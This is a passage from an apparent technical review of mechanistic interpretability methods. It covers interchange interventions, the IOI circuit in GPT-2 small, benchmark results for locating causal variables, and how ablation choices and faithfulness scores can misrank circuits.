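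Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an explanation is mostly right or completely misleading if 70% of interchange interventions succeed. For a carry variable tested on random pairs of inputs, 70% would be less impressive than it sounds, because about half of the pairs require no change in the output and a patch with no effect would pass all of them. If the alignment also passes all of those, it passes only about 40% of the pairs where the carry makes a difference.

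A low score also has several possible explanations. The model may not use the algorithm, it may use it on only some inputs, or the researchers may have looked in the wrong place. When Mueller and colleagues obtained poor results for the carry, they suggested that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a form that linear methods miss.

A higher score does not always mean a better explanation either. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and compared several causal models. One adds the first two numbers before the third. Another stores the total in a single variable and copies it to the output. The second model scores perfectly at every layer, because replacing all the network's information about the total always produces the other prompt's answer. But it does not explain how the network adds. A model that makes more claims about the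 intermediate steps has more opportunities to be wrong, so comparing the two by IIA alone favours the one that leaves those steps out.

Their solution is to let different inputs follow different causal models. A search assigns as many inputs as possible to models with informative steps while keeping IIA above a chosen level, and leaves the rest to the empty model. They call the share of inputs with an informative model the strength of the hypothesis and report it together with IIA. In a second task, determining the truth value of a logical expression, they found two models that each covered at most half of the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while a combination covered 75%. Because the search selects inputs by how well they score, the high IIA on those inputs is not independent evidence. Strength is more informative, although it does not explain why the network would treat some inputs differently.

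### The three variables in a circuit claim

The usual claim about a circuit is that the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything outside it. Geiger and colleagues show that this claim is itself a causal abstraction, with only three variables:

- *X* is the input.
- *Z* records whether the connections outside the circuit have been cut (1) or left intact (0).
- *Y* is the output.

The rule for the output is

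$$Y = \begin{cases} \mathcal{N}(X) & \text{if } Z = 0 \\ \mathcal{B}(X) & \text{if } Z = 1 \end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{N}(X)$ is the full network's output and $\mathcal{B}(X)$ is the output that the circuit should preserve. Ablating everything outside the circuit corresponds to setting *Z* to 1. If the circuit then produces $\mathcal{B}(X)$ for every relevant input, the three-variable model is an exact abstraction of the network. A faithfulness score such as 87% measures how close the network comes to this.

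The model has no variables for the circuit's internal steps, such as a list of names, a repeated name or a position, so testing it cannot provide evidence for or against those steps. According to Geiger and colleagues, even causal scrubbing reduces to these three variables, because researchers use the algorithm only to select which activations to swap and never intervene on the algorithm itself.

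To test an algorithm, researchers must align each of its intermediate variables with part of the network and predict what happens when they set that variable to a new value. The six patches of the S-Inhibition heads were an early experiment of this kind. But they replaced the heads' whole outputs, so they could not identify which directions carry the name signal and which carry the position signal.

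## How well do causal models built on circuits fit?

Mueller and colleagues tried to find the name signal and the position signal in the outputs of GPT-2 small's S-Inhibition heads. This is one task in the second part of their benchmark, which tests how well a method aligns a variable of a given causal model with part of a network. The other tasks are multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition and facts about cities.

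### A fitted causal model for the IOI task

The IOI model has two variables between the sentence and the output. One holds the repeated name, and the other holds the place where that name first appeared. The rule for the output compares each variable with the actual sentence. As before, the position and token signals are 1 if the variable matches the sentence and −1 if an intervention has inverted it. The output is a predicted logit difference:

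$$\text{logit difference} = 0.048 + 2.005\,S_{\mathrm{pos}} + 0.768\,S_{\mathrm{tok}}$$

The team got these numbers by repeating the patches of all four S-Inhibition heads on their own sentences and fitting a linear formula to the results. For the example sentence, with the names Mary, John, John, the model makes four predictions, where a positive value favours "Mary".

| Names in the counterfactual prompt | Position signal | Token signal | Predicted logit difference | Predicted answer |
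|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | 1 | 1 | 2.821 | Mary |
| John, Mary, Mary | 1 | −1 | 1.285 | Mary |
| John, Mary, John | −1 | 1 | −1.189 | John |
| Mary, John, Mary | −1 | −1 | −2.725 | John |

(One passage in the paper's appendix subtracts the logits the other way round, but the model would then predict the wrong name for ordinary sentences.)

Inverting the token signal lowers the prediction by 2 × 0.768 = 1.536, from 2.821 to 1.285, so the answer remains "Mary". If the position signal is already inverted, the same change takes the prediction from −1.189 to −2.725, and the answer remains "John". In this model, the position alone determines the answer and the name only affects the margin, whereas the three-step algorithm uses only the name.

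### Testing the two variables separately

Intervening on the name variable never changes the predicted answer, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) cannot show whether an alignment has found that variable. For this task, Mueller and colleagues instead measured the mean squared error between the predicted logit difference and the network's logit difference after patching.

They compared several ways of choosing what to patch. The simplest was to swap the whole outputs of some heads. After trying 14 combinations for each variable, they aligned the position with heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name with head 8.10. They also trained masks to select either individual units of the heads' outputs or principal components, the directions in which the outputs vary most. Finally, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn 32 directions for each variable.

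In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) later ran the benchmark with two added baselines, no intervention and a swap along random directions. They also repeated the DAS experiment. The baselines and the last row in the table below are theirs.

| What the patch replaces | Error, position | Error, name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.19 | 5.39 |
| Random directions | 5.87 | 3.69 |
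| Whole outputs of the chosen heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Selected units | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Selected principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Directions from DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Directions from DAS, repeated | 2.27 | 2.93 |

The evidence for the position variable is good. Every trained method reduces the error to about 2.2, far below both baselines. Muratore and Mathis also calculated IIA. IIA is 33.3% with no intervention, because one of the three kinds of counterfactual prompt leaves the position unchanged, and 40.5% with random directions. Their DAS directions reach 79.0%, but swapping the whole heads gives 77.2%, so learning specific directions adds little.

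For the name variable, applying no patch scores 100%, so a patch can only match or lower the score. The repeated DAS run scored 98.8%. Squared error is more informative here, but the repeated run's error was slightly larger than the error from swapping the whole output of head 8.10. The claim that the name has its own directions within the heads therefore depends mostly on a published figure, 2.08, that Muratore and Mathis could not reproduce.

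A low error on the name variable is also easier to achieve than it seems. Two of the three kinds of counterfactual prompt invert the name, which lowers the average prediction from 2.8 to about 1.8. A patch that slightly lowered the logit difference on every sentence would therefore reduce the error without transferring any information about names. This may be why even random directions help. An error of 2.08 means that the prediction for a single sentence is typically off by about 1.4, almost as much as the 1.5 change that inverting the name should produce. Some of this error would remain even with a perfect alignment, because the causal model can predict only four values, while the network's logit difference varies from sentence to sentence.

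### Where the network holds the position

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, had already used DAS to look for the position variable in GPT-2 small. The paper is part of a dispute about whether patching learned directions can mislead researchers, which a later section discusses. The team trained a single direction at each of several locations at the final "to" and measured IIA. Around layer 8, counted from zero, they found:

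| Location | IIA |
|---|---|
| Residual stream before layer 8 | about 11% |
| Combined output of the attention heads in layer 8 | about 48% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | about 70% |
| Activations inside the MLP layer | 4% |
| Any single attention head in layer 8 | 0% |

This agrees with the circuit on the main point, that attention heads around this layer add the position to the residual stream. The result for single heads is more surprising, because the circuit includes heads 8.6 and 8.10, yet even together they scored below 20%. Wu and colleagues concluded that the position is spread across many heads, although leaving out either of these two caused the largest drops.

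A head can carry information about the position and still score 0%, because IIA only counts patches after which the network gives the other name. A head that lowers the logit difference without reversing its sign therefore scores 0%. In the benchmark's results, swapping the output of head 8.6 alone reduced the error on the position from 16.19 to 5.81. Most likely, several heads contribute to a sum, and none contributes enough to change the answer alone.

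The IIA of 70% also fits the benchmark's 79% better once pairs that require no change of answer are excluded. All of Wu and colleagues' pairs seem to have required a change, since ineffective patches scored 0%, but a third of the benchmark's pairs did not. If DAS passed all of that third, it passed about 69% of the rest. Setting the position variable would then fail in both experiments in about three of every ten cases where it should change the answer, although GPT-2 small completes 96% of Wu and colleagues' sentences correctly.

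### A variable named too early

Both experiments treat the position as "first name or second name", although Kissane and colleagues found that the signal seems to record whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". The two descriptions always agree in a sentence that begins "When Mary and John", and the example template that Mueller and colleagues print also joins the names with "and". An alignment tested on such sentences gets the same score whichever description is right. Separating the two descriptions took prompts with "alongside" in place of "and".

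An interchange intervention tests how a variable sorts the prompts in the experiment. When researchers label the variable, they also make a claim about other prompts, and the label affects which prompts they think of testing. Someone who has decided that the variable is the order of the names will swap the names and lengthen the sentence, but has no reason to replace "and". Kissane and colleagues noticed the role of "and" because they started from sparse autoencoder features and examined the words on which those features were active.

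### A pointer for multiple-choice answers

The causal model for multiple-choice questions uses the position of the correct option as a pointer to its letter. Mueller and colleagues tested this model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and on simple questions about the colours of objects, where the prompt states the answer.

The table shows IIA for the pointer and for one variable from each of the other two tasks. In each layer, the team patched several token positions and kept the best score. The averages are over all layers. The column for random directions comes from Muratore and Mathis.

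| Variable | Network | Random directions, average | DAS, average | DAS, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option position, ARC-Easy | Gemma-2 2B | 33% | 76% | 88% |
| Option position, ARC-Easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 33% | 74% | 84% |
| Option position, colours | Gemma-2 2B | 33% | 77% | 93% |
| Option position, colours | Llama-3.1 8B | 33% | 77% | 91% |
| Option position, colours | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 33% | 78% | 100% |
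| Carry in addition | Gemma-2 2B | 26% | 31% | 35% |
| Carry in addition | Llama-3.1 8B | 26% | 54% | 65% |
| Country of a city | Gemma-2 2B | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| Country of a city | Llama-3.1 8B | 51% | 58% | 64% |

The pointer fits well in all three networks. An average over layers understates the fit, because a network may not yet have computed a variable in its first layers or may no longer use it in its last. In Gemma-2, DAS could isolate the pointer in the middle layers, first at the correct option's letter and then at the last token of the prompt.

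When the network completes statements about a city's country, continent or language, half of the tests ask about an attribute that the intervention should leave alone. A patch that does almost nothing therefore passes about half of the tests, so DAS's scores need to be compared with those of random directions. Mueller and colleagues took the results as evidence that DAS can separate the attributes, but for country it scores only 7 points higher than random directions on average. The gap is larger for continent in Gemma-2, where DAS scores 75% and random directions score 61%.

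The most demanding test of the pointer uses pairs of questions that differ in both the position of the right option and the letters, so transferring the position should give a different answer from transferring the letter. Muratore and Mathis tested 44 such pairs in Gemma-2. When they patched the DAS directions, the model answered with the letter at the transferred position 77.3% of the time and with the letter from the counterfactual question 5.3% of the time. When they copied the whole residual stream, these rates were 45.5% and 13.6%. The learned directions therefore mostly encode a position, separately from the letter.

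They also changed the labels without retraining the directions. With lowercase letters in both questions, every patch succeeded. Inserting the position from a question with the labels 1 to 4 into one with the original letters worked on at least 92% of pairs. But when the base question had digits as labels, the model's answer matched the inserted position only 45–49% of the time, compared with about 32% without a patch. Gemma-2 answers 95% of these questions correctly, so it must rely partly on something else when the labels are digits.

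Even where the pointer fits, it explains only the second half of the task. The causal model just uses a lookup table for the first half, which is getting from a question to the position of its answer. The pointer would fit equally well however the network worked out that metals conduct electricity.

Sparse autoencoder features did not help locate the pointer. On ARC-Easy, patching selected features scored 54% on average in Gemma-2 and 55% in Llama-3.1, while patching selected units of the residual stream scored 63% and 69%. Kissane and colleagues used such features to find a better hypothesis, which is a different task from locating a variable that researchers have already specified.

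### No clear carry

The causal model for addition is the school method with its carry variable. Half of the tests use random pairs of sums, and the other half use pairs chosen so that the carry always differs. Without any patch, the network would pass about half of the random pairs and none of the chosen ones, or 25% overall. Gemma-2's average of 31% is hardly better. (Published versions of the benchmark disagree on the scores for addition. Those given here are from the version that Muratore and Mathis could reproduce.)

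Mueller and colleagues found that Llama-3.1's average of 54% came from the choice of input pairs rather than from partial success. In one pair, the base input is 17 + 75 and the counterfactual input is 11 + 71. Setting the carry to 0 in the base sum should change the answer from 92 to 82. But 11 + 71 is also 82, so patching in the tens digit of that answer, or the whole answer, would also give 82.

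Random pairs can distinguish the carry from the tens digit of the answer. With 17 + 25 as the base input and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual input, transferring the carry should give 32, and transferring the tens digit of the answer should give 72. On random pairs, the alignment failed completely. The directions that DAS found in Llama-3.1 probably represent the tens digit of the answer.

Muratore and Mathis found that ordinary scoring may understate what a patch does in Gemma-2, which writes its answers one digit at a time. At one layer, their method scored 46.3% when the network could write any number, but 71.3% when they compared only the probabilities of the sum with the carry and the sum without it. The patch often shifted probability toward the intended sum, but the network then wrote a third number. Since the two sums differ by ten, this result also does not show whether the patch moved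 a carry or the tens digit.

The networks may hold a carry in a form that linear methods cannot find, or they may not add column by column. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) identified a circuit for arithmetic and found that many of its neurons each apply a narrow heuristic, such as favouring certain answers when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. For 17 + 25, one neuron might favour answers between 35 and 45 and another might favour answers that end in 2, and only 42 satisfies both. Such a computation does not have to record whether the last digits sum to ten or more, so there may be no carry for an experimenter to set.

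On this account, the circuit for addition is real, but the school algorithm is the wrong description of it. The account predicts the low scores for the carry, although a carry that the model encodes nonlinearly would produce them too.

The earlier paper *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) also found that MLP layers were decisive, in a simpler numerical task. It examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible ending is a number above 32. The last MLP layers in the circuit it identified raise the probability of later years. A causal model of this behaviour needs little more than the start year and a rule that favours larger numbers, so it need not specify the kind of intermediate steps that make addition difficult to model.

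### Inputs that the causal model does not cover

The benchmark discards pairs when the network answers wrongly, so the number discarded depends on the network. Llama-3.1 gets 96% of the additions right and Gemma-2 gets 65%. On ARC-Easy, Gemma-2 answers 79% of the original questions correctly, but only 57% when the options have random letters. Its score of 76% for the pointer therefore applies only to the pairs the benchmark keeps.

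Muratore and Mathis examined some of the excluded cases. They trained directions on 2,241 science questions without removing those that Gemma-2 got wrong. They then tested 111 pairs in which Gemma-2 answered the counterfactual question wrongly, and checked whether the patch transferred its mistaken choice:

| Training target for the directions | Answer follows the mistaken choice |
|---|---|
| The correct answers | 72.1% |
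| Gemma-2's top answer | 79.3% |
| Gemma-2's probabilities for all four options | 85.9% |
| No patch | 30.6% |

So the variable is better described as the position of the option the network has chosen, whether or not that option is correct. In the benchmark's causal model, it is the position of the correct option, but the two descriptions always give the same position once examples the network answers incorrectly are excluded.

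When a causal model fits some inputs and fails on others, researchers can restrict it to the inputs it fits, which is the idea behind Pîslar and colleagues' combined models. The restricted model is more accurate but covers fewer inputs. For example, suppose that half the questions in a set have letters as labels and half have digits, and that the pointer passes 94% of tests on the first half and 47% on the second, roughly as in Muratore and Mathis's experiment. Its IIA is about 71% on the whole set and rises to 94% if it is restricted to the questions with letters, but it then covers only half of the set. An empty model, which only copies the final answer, could cover the other half. The combination would then score very well overall without explaining how the network answers questions with digits.

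In this example, the type of label gives a reason for the split, which researchers can check on new questions. Addition could be harder. If a network adds with many narrow heuristics, an accurate combined model might need dozens of parts, each covering only a few sums.

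## Do faithfulness scores pick out the real mechanism?

A causal model like the one for the IOI task starts from a circuit, which researchers usually justify by its faithfulness score. If the wrong components can score well, they may align the causal model's variables with parts of the network that matter little, or leave out parts that matter a lot.

### One circuit, many scores

In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared how seven earlier papers had tested their circuits or located a behaviour, and found that no two had used the same procedure. Wang and colleagues had reported that the IOI circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues scored that circuit again under several procedures.

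| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Resample from one other prompt instead of using a mean | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
| Ablate at every token position instead of those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences where the repeated name comes first | Higher |
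| Average the percentages for each prompt, instead of dividing one average by the other | Higher |

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This left every connection among the circuit's 26 heads intact, including connections that are not part of the circuit. Ablating those connections as well tests their claim more closely. When Miller and colleagues did this at the circuit's own token positions, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit as described favours the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does.

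The last row of the table concerns only arithmetic. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average of 2 by the model's average of 2.5 gives a score of 80%. But the circuit recovers 50% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, which average to 125%.

The scores for single prompts also vary widely. The middle half can span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores reach tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the model barely prefers one name over the other. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit and the model behave quite differently on many prompts.

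Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other circuits. One helps Pythia 2.8B, a mid-sized language model, recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Under resampling, this circuit's accuracy fell to 0%, which is worse than guessing. The replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the ablation inserted a wrong answer. The original study of this circuit sought only to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the result does not refute it.

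### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that the correct circuit depends on the choice of ablation as well as the set of prompts. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer that other researchers compiled from a program, so its mechanism is known. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection from the input to an attention head supplies only the positions of the characters. Positions are the same for every string, so resampling preserves this information and makes the connection seem unnecessary, but zero ablation removes the information and the connection becomes essential.

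This ambiguity had already affected a published comparison. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other search methods on compiled transformers, and none fully recovered the correct circuit. But they scored the methods against the circuit that zero ablation requires, while the methods searched with resampling. Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the circuit that resampling requires and adapted two of them to search over connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

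For IOI, zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation over similar sentences does not. Either test is reasonable, and researchers only need to state which they mean. But the score also changes with the number of reference prompts and the order of averaging, and these choices do not correspond to different tasks.

A single percentage also combines several properties that a good circuit should have. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduced separate statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it is minimal. Of six circuits from the literature, those that researchers had hard-coded into a model matched the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. Since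 some circuits can pass the tests, the discovered circuits probably don't fall short just because the standards are impossible to meet.

### Prompts that the model gets wrong

GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name in fewer than 1% of IOI sentences, so an average score is almost unaffected by whether a circuit reproduces those mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined these mistakes separately. They generated 100,000 sentences, found 884 on which the model preferred the wrong name, and checked how often each circuit made the same choice as the model.

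The last two columns below compare the model's errors with correct answers it gave by a similarly narrow margin. All figures are for mean ablation.

| Circuit for IOI | Agreement, model right | Agreement, model wrong | Model right, matched margins | Model wrong, matched margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
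| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right answer. The 26 heads therefore correctly answered about 85% of the sentences that the full model got wrong. Choosing names at random would have reproduced more of the errors. The three automatic methods selected circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes, so they did not simply reward correct answers. EAP-IG reproduced the most errors, but it also kept about 6,500 connections, compared with 402 for ACDC.

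Part of the gap could arise because the model's errors tend to have small margins. If the model scores "John" only slightly above "Mary", almost any disturbance can change the answer to "Mary". The matched columns control for this, and large gaps remain for all four IOI circuits, though the gap for EAP-IG shrinks from 57 points to 40.

On other tasks, narrow margins explain more of the gap between how well circuits reproduce correct answers and errors. Zhang and colleagues also tested EAP-IG circuits on multiple-choice science questions. On the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. It matched only 46.7% of correct answers with similarly narrow margins, so the gap disappeared. In Gemma-2, gaps of 15 to 21 points persisted on the easier questions at several circuit sizes. Circuits commonly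 reproduce errors less well than correct answers, but when the task was to complete a Python function's documentation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly better.

These results also depend on the ablation method. Under resampling, the 26 heads reproduced 40.6% of the IOI errors, but their agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. With Li and Janson's optimal constants, they reproduced only 10.0% of the errors, so misleading information from replacement prompts (spoofing) cannot be the only reason the heads fail to reproduce the rest.

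### What the IOI circuit leaves out

To find out where the errors come from, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add to Wang and colleagues' circuit. They had 3,574 combinations of a head and a token position to choose from, and the search selected 63. They then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new sentences, which included 225 errors:

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Correct answers reproduced |
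|---|---|---|
| Original 26 heads | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| With the 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |
| With random additions of the same structure | 17.3–41.3% (median 29.3%) | not reported |
| Original, with a constant bonus for the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.9% |

The last two rows are controls. The median for the random additions is about twice the original figure, so some of the improvement comes simply from enlarging the circuit. The constant bonus tests whether the original circuit merely favours the right name too strongly. If so, shifting every answer slightly towards the repeated name should recover the errors, but it recovers few. The selected heads must therefore carry information about which sentences the model gets wrong.

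The improved version reproduced 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers. Correct answers are so much more common than errors that even a small drop in agreement on them affects many sentences. On a further 5,200 sentences, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the search's half-point limit.

One of the model's errors occurs after "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which it completes with "Courtney". In many of the recovered errors, the object (here "bone") affects how the S-Inhibition heads read the second mention of the repeated name. Their weakened or altered signal then lets the Name Movers attend to the wrong name. Zhang and colleagues tested this in two ways:

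- They passed only the altered signal from the S-Inhibition heads to the queries of the Name Movers in the original circuit. This reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.
- They replaced the information that the added heads take from the object with information from the same sentence with "snack" as the object. This restored the right answer in 107 cases. When they held the S-Inhibition heads at their earlier outputs, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared.

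A second, smaller effect comes from five heads in the first layer that change how later heads represent the right name. In 35 of the 137 cases, this change was enough to produce the wrong answer.

So the original circuit seems to identify the main route correctly. The same heads determine the name when the model succeeds and when it fails, but they respond to inputs that the circuit leaves out. A causal model has the same gap if its only variables are the repeated name and that name's position, because nothing in it depends on the object. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues could not reveal this gap because it excludes the model's errors.

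### A circuit in altered surroundings

Ablation is meant to isolate a circuit from the rest of the network, but it also changes the inputs to the remaining components. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion.

Suppose a component R increases the logit difference by the amount its input exceeds 3. On one prompt, R receives 2 from component A and 3 from component B, so it adds 2. A researcher proposes a circuit of A and R, leaving out B. A rival circuit consists of two other components, which together add 0.5 whatever the rest of the network does.

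| What R receives in place of B's signal | Added by A and R | Added by the rival circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (nothing ablated) | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 (mean over reference prompts) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 (value from another prompt) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 0 | 0.5 |

In the intact network, A and R contribute four times as much as the rival, but the rival ranks higher under both resampling and zero ablation because it does not depend on anything outside itself.

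R does nothing without B, but whether the score should penalise the first circuit for omitting B depends on what B does. If B's signal helps to identify the right name, B belongs in the circuit. If it only keeps R within its working range, A and R may still be a good account of how the name is chosen. Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods should represent a circuit's computation and its supporting context separately.

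### Choosing between circuits of the same size

Geng and colleagues tested how often the score misranks a pair of circuits, with the worse circuit scoring better. They ran four search methods 30 times on each of four tasks in pretrained models, including IOI and the comparison of years, and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. The score measured how closely a circuit's output distribution matched the model's. They judged a circuit better if it gave the model's own answer more often on 100 other prompts, always under resampling. For the comparison of years, any sensible answer counted.

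| Search method | Misranked, score with resampling | Score with mean ablation | Score with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP, which learns a mask | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Scores based on the logit difference and on probabilities had similar overall misranking rates under resampling, at 16% and 18%. The search methods don't explain the misranking either. When the team made circuits by swapping some components of published circuits for others, resampling still misranked 4–8% of pairs on each task.

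They then examined whether context distortion causes these mistakes. They selected 100 misranked pairs, half of them from models with known circuits. In each pair, the two circuits differed by at least half a point, and the score misranked them in the same way on two sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored some of the ablated signals to their values in the intact model and checked whether the score now ranked the better circuit higher. It did for 96 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

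This is good evidence that the surroundings affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that distortion is the main cause. The team tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and counted a success if any one set worked on both sets of prompts. They ran no matched controls, so it is unclear how often the same procedure would overturn a correct ranking. The restored signals may also provide information about the answer that neither circuit could compute itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

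### How serious the misranking is

The study also uses resampling to define the better circuit, so context distortion could affect that standard as well as the score. In the first column of results, the score and the standard use the same kind of ablation. A misranking there means that circuits ranked differently when judged on matching the model's whole distribution than when judged on matching its top answer, with different prompts used for each. In the other two columns, the score and the standard use different ablations. Some of those misrankings may just reflect Miller and colleagues' finding that the choice of ablation changes which circuit scores better.

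Most of the mistakes under resampling are also small. The median difference between the two circuits in a misranked pair was 0.67 percentage points. Each circuit ran 300 times, on 100 prompts with three different replacement prompts each, so the median difference is about two answers. Another set of test prompts could easily reverse it. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 percentage points or more.

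The score usually ranks the better circuit higher. Across the four methods under resampling, it misranked 18% of pairs. In another 15%, the two circuits did equally well on the yardstick, and it ranked nearly all of the rest correctly. The score was therefore wrong for about one in five of the pairs in which one circuit was better.

Mean and zero ablation did worse. For IOI, the score with mean ablation misranked 271 of 435 pairs of EAP-IG circuits, more than the half expected by chance. The score with zero ablation misranked 53% of pairs among altered versions of the circuit for comparing years. In those pairs, the circuit it ranked higher gave a sensible answer about 26 percentage points less often on average than the other.

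The error and misranking studies do not independently confirm each other, because the same six researchers worked on both, with one additional author on the error study. The error study is more convincing because its main gaps on IOI are tens of points wide, and its search for missing heads led to specific inputs that the team could test by intervention.

### What a high score still supports

A high score is evidence that a circuit's components can produce the model's usual answers on similar prompts when everything else is ablated in one particular way. Most sets of components of the same size can't do this. When Geng and colleagues swapped 20% of the connections in the published IOI circuit for others, its agreement with the model's answers fell from 99% to 66% on average. A large difference in score between two circuits of equal size under the same ablation is therefore worth taking seriously,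 but a small one is not, especially if another ablation reverses it.

InterpBench allows a more direct check because its models have known circuits. Geng and colleagues compared the known circuits of ten of these models with altered versions of the same size. With resampling, the faithfulness score misranked 50 of 1,769 pairs, never by as much as 5 points. With zero ablation, it misranked 539, most by more than 5 points. But many of the altered circuits were badly damaged, which made them easy to reject.

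Circuits from a good search method are harder to tell apart from the real one. On nine of the ten models, EAP-IG's circuits matched the model's answers more often on average than the known circuit did, and on the tenth both matched them every time. How well the circuits reproduce behaviour would therefore have given no reason to pick the one that researchers had built into the model.

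## Does a circuit hold for other prompts and other models?

Wang and colleagues tested their account of the IOI task on sentences they had not used to find the circuit. They inserted a second mention of the indirect object between the two halves of the story, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occur twice before the model answers. In the control passages, the extra sentence repeats the giver's name, John, instead.

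| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of "Mary" | Wrong name scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI sentences | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control rules out the longer text as the cause of the errors. On these prompts, the three-step algorithm would remove both names and have no answer left. This correctly suggests that the prompts are difficult, but a model that followed the algorithm could only guess, while GPT-2 small still ranks the right name higher 77% of the time. A causal model with one variable for the repeated name and one for its position has the same problem, because each variable now has two possible values. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but they did not work out the mechanism. They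 also conceded that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

### A circuit that outperforms the model

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested both the circuit and the full model on prompts they generated, 200 with one extra mention of the indirect object and 200 with two.

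| Mentions of Mary | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The paper puts the model's accuracy with two mentions at about 89%, a figure calculated by converting the average logit difference into a probability, not by counting right answers. The same conversion gives 77% for the model with three mentions, and 94% and 96% for the circuit.

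The circuit does better because researchers test it with some of its heads switched on at only one position. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes the Duplicate Token and Induction heads only at the second "John", so researchers mean-ablate these heads everywhere else, including at the second "Mary". The S-Inhibition heads then receive the information that John is repeated but not that Mary is, and they steer the Name Movers away from "John". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, where S2 is the second mention of the subject.

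Attention patterns support this explanation. S-Inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 mostly attend to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 small still usually gets the answer right.

The circuit's high logit difference is therefore not evidence that the explanation extends to these prompts. The circuit lacks inputs that mislead the model, as with the errors that Zhang and colleagues studied.

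### The same heads with more inputs

Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on these prompts to find out how the full model handles them. The same Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no other head was important enough to join either class. The circuit did need new connections to let the later mentions of "Mary" reach the Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads, so the team added 10 edges to the original 110 for each extra mention.

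With these edges, the circuit's logit difference fell to 1.62 for two mentions and 0.97 for three, or 77% and 79% of the full model's. The circuit became worse at the task but more faithful, because the signal from the second "Mary" works against the right answer. The procedure partly guaranteed that all 26 heads would be reused, since the team started from the old circuit and only added to it. Their search of the whole model for further Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads is better evidence of reuse.

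These results fit a broader rule than the three-step algorithm. Each repeated name produces a signal against predicting that name, and when two names are repeated, the signals compete. Ordinary IOI sentences repeat only one name, so they cannot reveal this competition.

It is less clear what decides the outcome. Both the model and the extended circuit do better when the indirect object is the first name mentioned. Nainani and colleagues suspect that Previous Token head 2.2, which mostly attends to whichever name came first, is the cause. But if Mary comes first, more attention to her name should help the circuit detect the repetition, and so lower its score. They observed the opposite, so head 2.2 is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

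### Circuits found on different versions of the task

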